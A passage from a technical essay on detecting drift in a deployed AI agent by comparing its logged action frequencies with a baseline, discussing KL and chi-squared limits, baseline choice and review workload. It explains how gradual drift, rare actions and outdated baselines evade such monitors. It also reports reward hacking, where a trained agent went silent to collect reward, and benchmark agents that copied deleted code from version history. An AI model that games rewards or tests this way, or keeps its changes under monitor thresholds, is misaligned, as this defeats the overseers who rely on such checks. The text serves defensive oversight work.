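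The rarer an action is, the more its probability can increase in relative terms for a given KL divergence. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that when training keeps an agent's KL divergence from its old behaviour within a fixed limit, an action with an old probability of δ can rise to a probability of the order of 1/ln(1/δ), which falls very slowly as δ shrinks. Under a fixed limit on chi-squared divergence, Σ (P − Q)²/Q, the same action can rise only to the order of √δ. The table applies these bounds to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 0.2, which are equivalent for small changes.

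| Baseline share of the action | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Exact limit from KL divergence | Limit from chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.4% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.01% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 0.46% |
| 0.0001% | 22.4% | 1.2% | 0.045% |

At 0.1 nats, an action that the agent used to take once in a million calls could have become 12,000 times as common. The chi-squared divergence is much stricter about rare actions, but it is unstable. If an action with a baseline share of one in a million occurs once in a 500-call window, it adds about 4 to the chi-squared divergence, twenty times the whole budget. The same call adds about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. To use the chi-squared divergence, the bank would also have to know the baseline share of an action it had almost never seen.

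Pinsker's inequality works better in training, where the aim is to limit the overall change, than for an operator who needs to limit one particular action. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, uses the inequality to show that a KL limit in every situation also limits how far the agent's choices can shift in each one.

The remedy is a separate rule for each serious action. The bank could have a person check every deletion, which would take six checks a day, compared with about 250 for every search. It could also require approval before the agent deletes an account, or raise an alarm at the first export. These rules need only a single event and no baseline. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious, so a harm that nobody thought of will have no rule. The log also has to record enough detail, such as which record the agent deleted,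 to distinguish a mistaken deletion from a proper one.

### Faulty, rolling and ageing baselines

If the agent was faulty during the baseline period the operator chose, the divergence can stay low while the fault remains and rise when it is fixed. Suppose a bug made the bank's agent delete too many records while the bank recorded its baseline, so that deletions made up 5% of calls. As long as the bug remains, the divergence is close to zero. When the bank fixes it and deletions fall to 1%, the divergence rises to 0.025 nats, which is well above the 1% limit for a 500-call window if the bank uses two categories, deletions and all other calls.

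The bank could avoid this by checking the baseline sessions before adopting them and leaving out those that went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does something similar by building its reference only from successful runs. (Its monitor measures the model's internal activations, so an operator with only a log could copy the selection but not the measurement.)

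Limiting the baseline to successful sessions creates a new difference, because the window still contains failures. Suppose searches make up 45% of calls in successful sessions and 80% in failed ones, where the agent keeps looking for a record it can't find, and failed sessions account for a fifth of all calls. Searches then make up 52% of an unchanged agent's calls overall. The agent diverges from the filtered baseline by 0.0098 nats in every window, above the 5% limit of 0.0058 for this two-category comparison. The bank would have to filter the window too, which would delay the score until someone had judged the sessions. Success is also an imperfect test, because an agent can satisfy a customer and delete the wrong record in the same session.

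Replacing the baseline regularly hides gradual drift, as the January to March example showed for two steps. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that when a category's share p shifts by a small amount g, the divergence is approximately g²/(2p(1 − p)). Ten equal shifts in the same direction therefore produce about 100 times the divergence of one. If the bank renews its baseline every week and each weekly comparison shows 0.002 nats of drift in the same direction, the divergence from the original baseline after ten weeks is about 0.2 nats.

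If calls are divided into looking and acting, such a drift could raise the share of acting calls from 10% to about 35% in ten weeks. (The exact divergence from the original is then 0.23 nats, since the approximation is less accurate for large changes.) If the bank compares each day's 500 calls with the previous week's 3,500, the 1% limit is 0.0076 nats, and only about one day in ten would exceed it. Slower drift is even harder to notice. At a quarter of the divergence per week, the agent would take 20 weeks to move as far from the original.

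*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a monitor with this property. It compares each score with a moving average, which it updates at every step:

new average = λ × current score + (1 − λ) × old average.

The monitor raises an alarm when the gap between the score and the average is too large compared with the score's recent variation. If the score rises by g at each step, the gap levels off at g(1 − λ)/λ. With λ = 0.1 and g = 0.01, the gap never exceeds 0.09, even after 100 steps, when the score has risen by 1. This kind of monitor detects sudden changes well, but its response to gradual ones depends on their speed rather than their total size.

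A fixed baseline measures the full distance, but it becomes outdated. Marín and Chaudhary call this calibration decay, meaning that settings chosen for one set of conditions stop fitting as conditions change. An outdated baseline raises the score and can also hide a fault. Suppose refunds stay at half of the bank's tasks permanently. The write count then diverges from the old baseline by 0.062 nats every week, and the staff get used to it. If the agent later starts to neglect refunds, as in the example above, the score falls to zero, so the fault makes the agent look more normal than before.

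One solution is for the bank to update only the part of the baseline it expects to change. It can reweight the task mix each week and keep the agent's frequencies within each task fixed until a person has reviewed the new ones. The reviews must be regular, and the reviewer needs the full history because each small change may look reasonable compared with the last.

Another option is to renew the reference from cases with known answers. When at least half of its automated judges drift at the same time, *Qualixar OS* resets their reference distributions using a held-out "golden" set of evaluation cases. The bank could keep a similar set of test jobs, have staff check the agent's work on them, and compare later runs of the same jobs with the checked runs. It should not compare them with live traffic, which will have a different mix of tasks. The bank should also investigate before any reset,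 because if a bad model update made all the judges drift together, an automatic reset could make the update's effects part of the new reference.

### A recorded baseline and a safe reference

All these baselines record what an agent did. Some theoretical work instead compares behaviour with a reference that is safe by definition. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Moltbook is a social network for AI agents), Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for groups of agents that learn from one another's output without human feedback. They define an ideal distribution of outputs that meets human safety standards, assume that almost all of its probability falls within a set of safe outputs, and measure safety by the divergence of the ideal from the system's actual distribution. The reference comes first, so in the notation used here the measure is D(Q‖P).

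Let s be the share of the ideal distribution that falls in the safe set and t the share of the system's outputs that does. Merging all safe outputs into one category and all others into a second can't raise the divergence, so

D(Q‖P) ≥ s ln( s / t ) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s) / (1 − t) ).

If 99% of the baseline's outputs are safe and the system's share has fallen to 90%, D(Q‖P) is at least 0.071 nats. D(P‖Q), which puts the system's distribution first, is at least 0.144 nats. So with this baseline, if D(P‖Q) is below 0.144 nats, more than 90% of the system's outputs must be safe.

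A recorded baseline gives no such guarantee. The inequality still holds, but s is then the share of the agent's actions that were safe during the baseline period. If 10% of those actions were harmful, a divergence of zero means that 10% of its actions are still harmful.

Even with a safe reference, a large divergence doesn't prove that the system is unsafe. Wang, Li and colleagues use the chain rule as in the example of refunds and enquiries, but with safe and unsafe outputs. They split the divergence into a part from the change in the safe share and parts from changes within the safe and unsafe sets. Suppose the reference spreads its safe outputs evenly over ten kinds of answer, and the system gives only one of them. If 99% of outputs are safe in both, D(P‖Q) is 2.28 nats even though the harmful share is the same. Wang, Li and colleagues count this narrowing as a loss of safety too. That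 is defensible for a system that should give varied advice, but narrow output is a different problem from harmful output.

In practice, nobody has the ideal distribution. Wang, Li and colleagues don't assume that anyone can write it down or sample from it, and their experiments don't measure the divergence. Instead, they track how often attacks succeed in getting harmful answers, how harmful those answers are, and how truthfully the agents answer questions over 20 rounds of self-training. For monitoring, they suggest comparing the current agents with an initial safe baseline and restoring the last verified checkpoint when the divergence gets too large. The recorded baseline would then stand in for the ideal, but it can be trusted only as far as someone has checked it. In their own test with reinforcement learning, the harmfulness score under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no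 harm) to 5, so with a baseline recorded at the start, a score of 3.6 would have counted as normal.

### Small divergence and unwanted behaviour

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to its reference in KL divergence and still behave in ways its designers would never accept. The paper is about the KL penalty in training, D(P‖Q), where P is the new policy and Q is the reference, or base policy, a model that imitates trusted people.

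An imitator never knows for certain what the people it imitates would do in a new situation, so a careful one gives some probability to actions they would never take. Some rules that fit the people's record so far have the form "act like these people until a certain event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". Until the event happens, such a rule makes the same predictions as a rule that always imitates them, so no evidence counts against it.

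If the extra behaviour takes k bits to describe, an imitator that favours simple explanations assigns at least 2⁻ᵏ of its total probability to rules that include it. An agent that follows such a rule then diverges from the imitator by at most k bits in total, however long it runs. If k were 20, the total would be at most 13.9 nats, or an average of 0.0014 nats per action over 10,000 actions. More training data doesn't remove the problem, because situations that are both simple and new keep arising.

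The proof assumes an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Its divergence from Mixtral, an open language model, was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were reliably scored as neutral, for half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added very little. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

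This is good evidence that an agent's behaviour can change completely while its average divergence stays low. It doesn't show how a log-based score would perform, since the experiment trained an agent to maximise reward within a KL limit. Still, a smoothed baseline shares one weakness with the imitator. Adding half a count gives exports a probability of 0.05% even if the bank's agent has never exported anything, so an agent that makes one export in every 2,000 calls matches the smoothed baseline exactly. More generally, behaviour that stays close to the baseline frequencies will not raise the score, whatever its purpose or effect.

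Cohen and colleagues nevertheless prefer KL divergence to total variation distance. A limit on total variation treats all shifts in probability of the same size alike, so an agent could put the whole permitted shift on the worst possible action. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that earn the most reward become more likely, even when the base policy perfectly imitates the trusted people. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions to avoid. With KL divergence, any agent with a finite divergence from the base policy cannot take an action that is impossible under that policy.

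Shifts of the same size in an agent's logged calls can give very different KL divergences, depending on how common the action was in the baseline. Moving one percentage point of calls to an action that already made up half of them gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats. Moving it to an action with a baseline share of one in a million gives 0.082 nats, about 400 times as much. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

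One proposal for training is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the trusted people, and requests help when those models' predictions differ. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. The bank can apply the idea more simply by sending the first use of any action missing from the baseline to a person for review. This causes more interruptions, especially after the bank adds new tools.

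### The divergence as a prompt for investigation

Defenders of frequency comparisons can accept all these examples, because a monitor that helps people decide where to look can be useful without measuring safety. If a high score only leads to a review, a workload shift takes some of the reviewer's time, whereas under RiskGate's rule it could block legitimate work.

The best evidence for this use comes from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which presents a tool that compares different groups of agents and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group. A language model summarises each action, and the tool places similar summaries close together on a map and shows where the groups' densities differ. The tool does not compute a KL divergence, but it relies on the same idea that misbehaviour often changes the distribution of actions. Zhong et al. state that "not every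 distributional anomaly is misbehavior" and leave the judgement to a person.

The tool revealed a flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code. The deleted code was still in the project's version history, and some agents had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a second benchmark, the tool pointed to a known exploit of the same kind that made up only 79 of 4,006 actions. A language model acting as judge had called such an action "a routine investigation step".

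Across three benchmarks, a reviewer who followed the tool's order reached a confirmed problem after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Comparing groups accounted for only part of this gain. When Zhong and colleagues removed the comparison but kept the rest of the method, the average position of the first problem barely changed in two of the benchmarks but rose from 4 to 62 in the third.

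A reviewer learns much less from a single KL divergence than from a map of individual actions. The divergence might also not have revealed the exploit in the second benchmark. If the log recorded every terminal command under the same tool name, looking through the version history would have counted as one more routine command. To get a similar benefit, the bank would need categories that separate such actions from routine commands, and its reviewers would need the underlying records as well as the divergence.

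Such monitoring takes little computation. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that computes 60 measurements at each step of a live agent in a median of 674 microseconds, and counting tool names takes far less work. Most of the effort is in reviewing alarms. Hourly windows with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year, which would take about 15 hours to review at ten minutes each. That is a modest amount of time for an early look at changes that nobody anticipated, provided that the bank keeps its separate rules for deletions and exports and doesn't treat a week without alarms as proof that the agent is safe.
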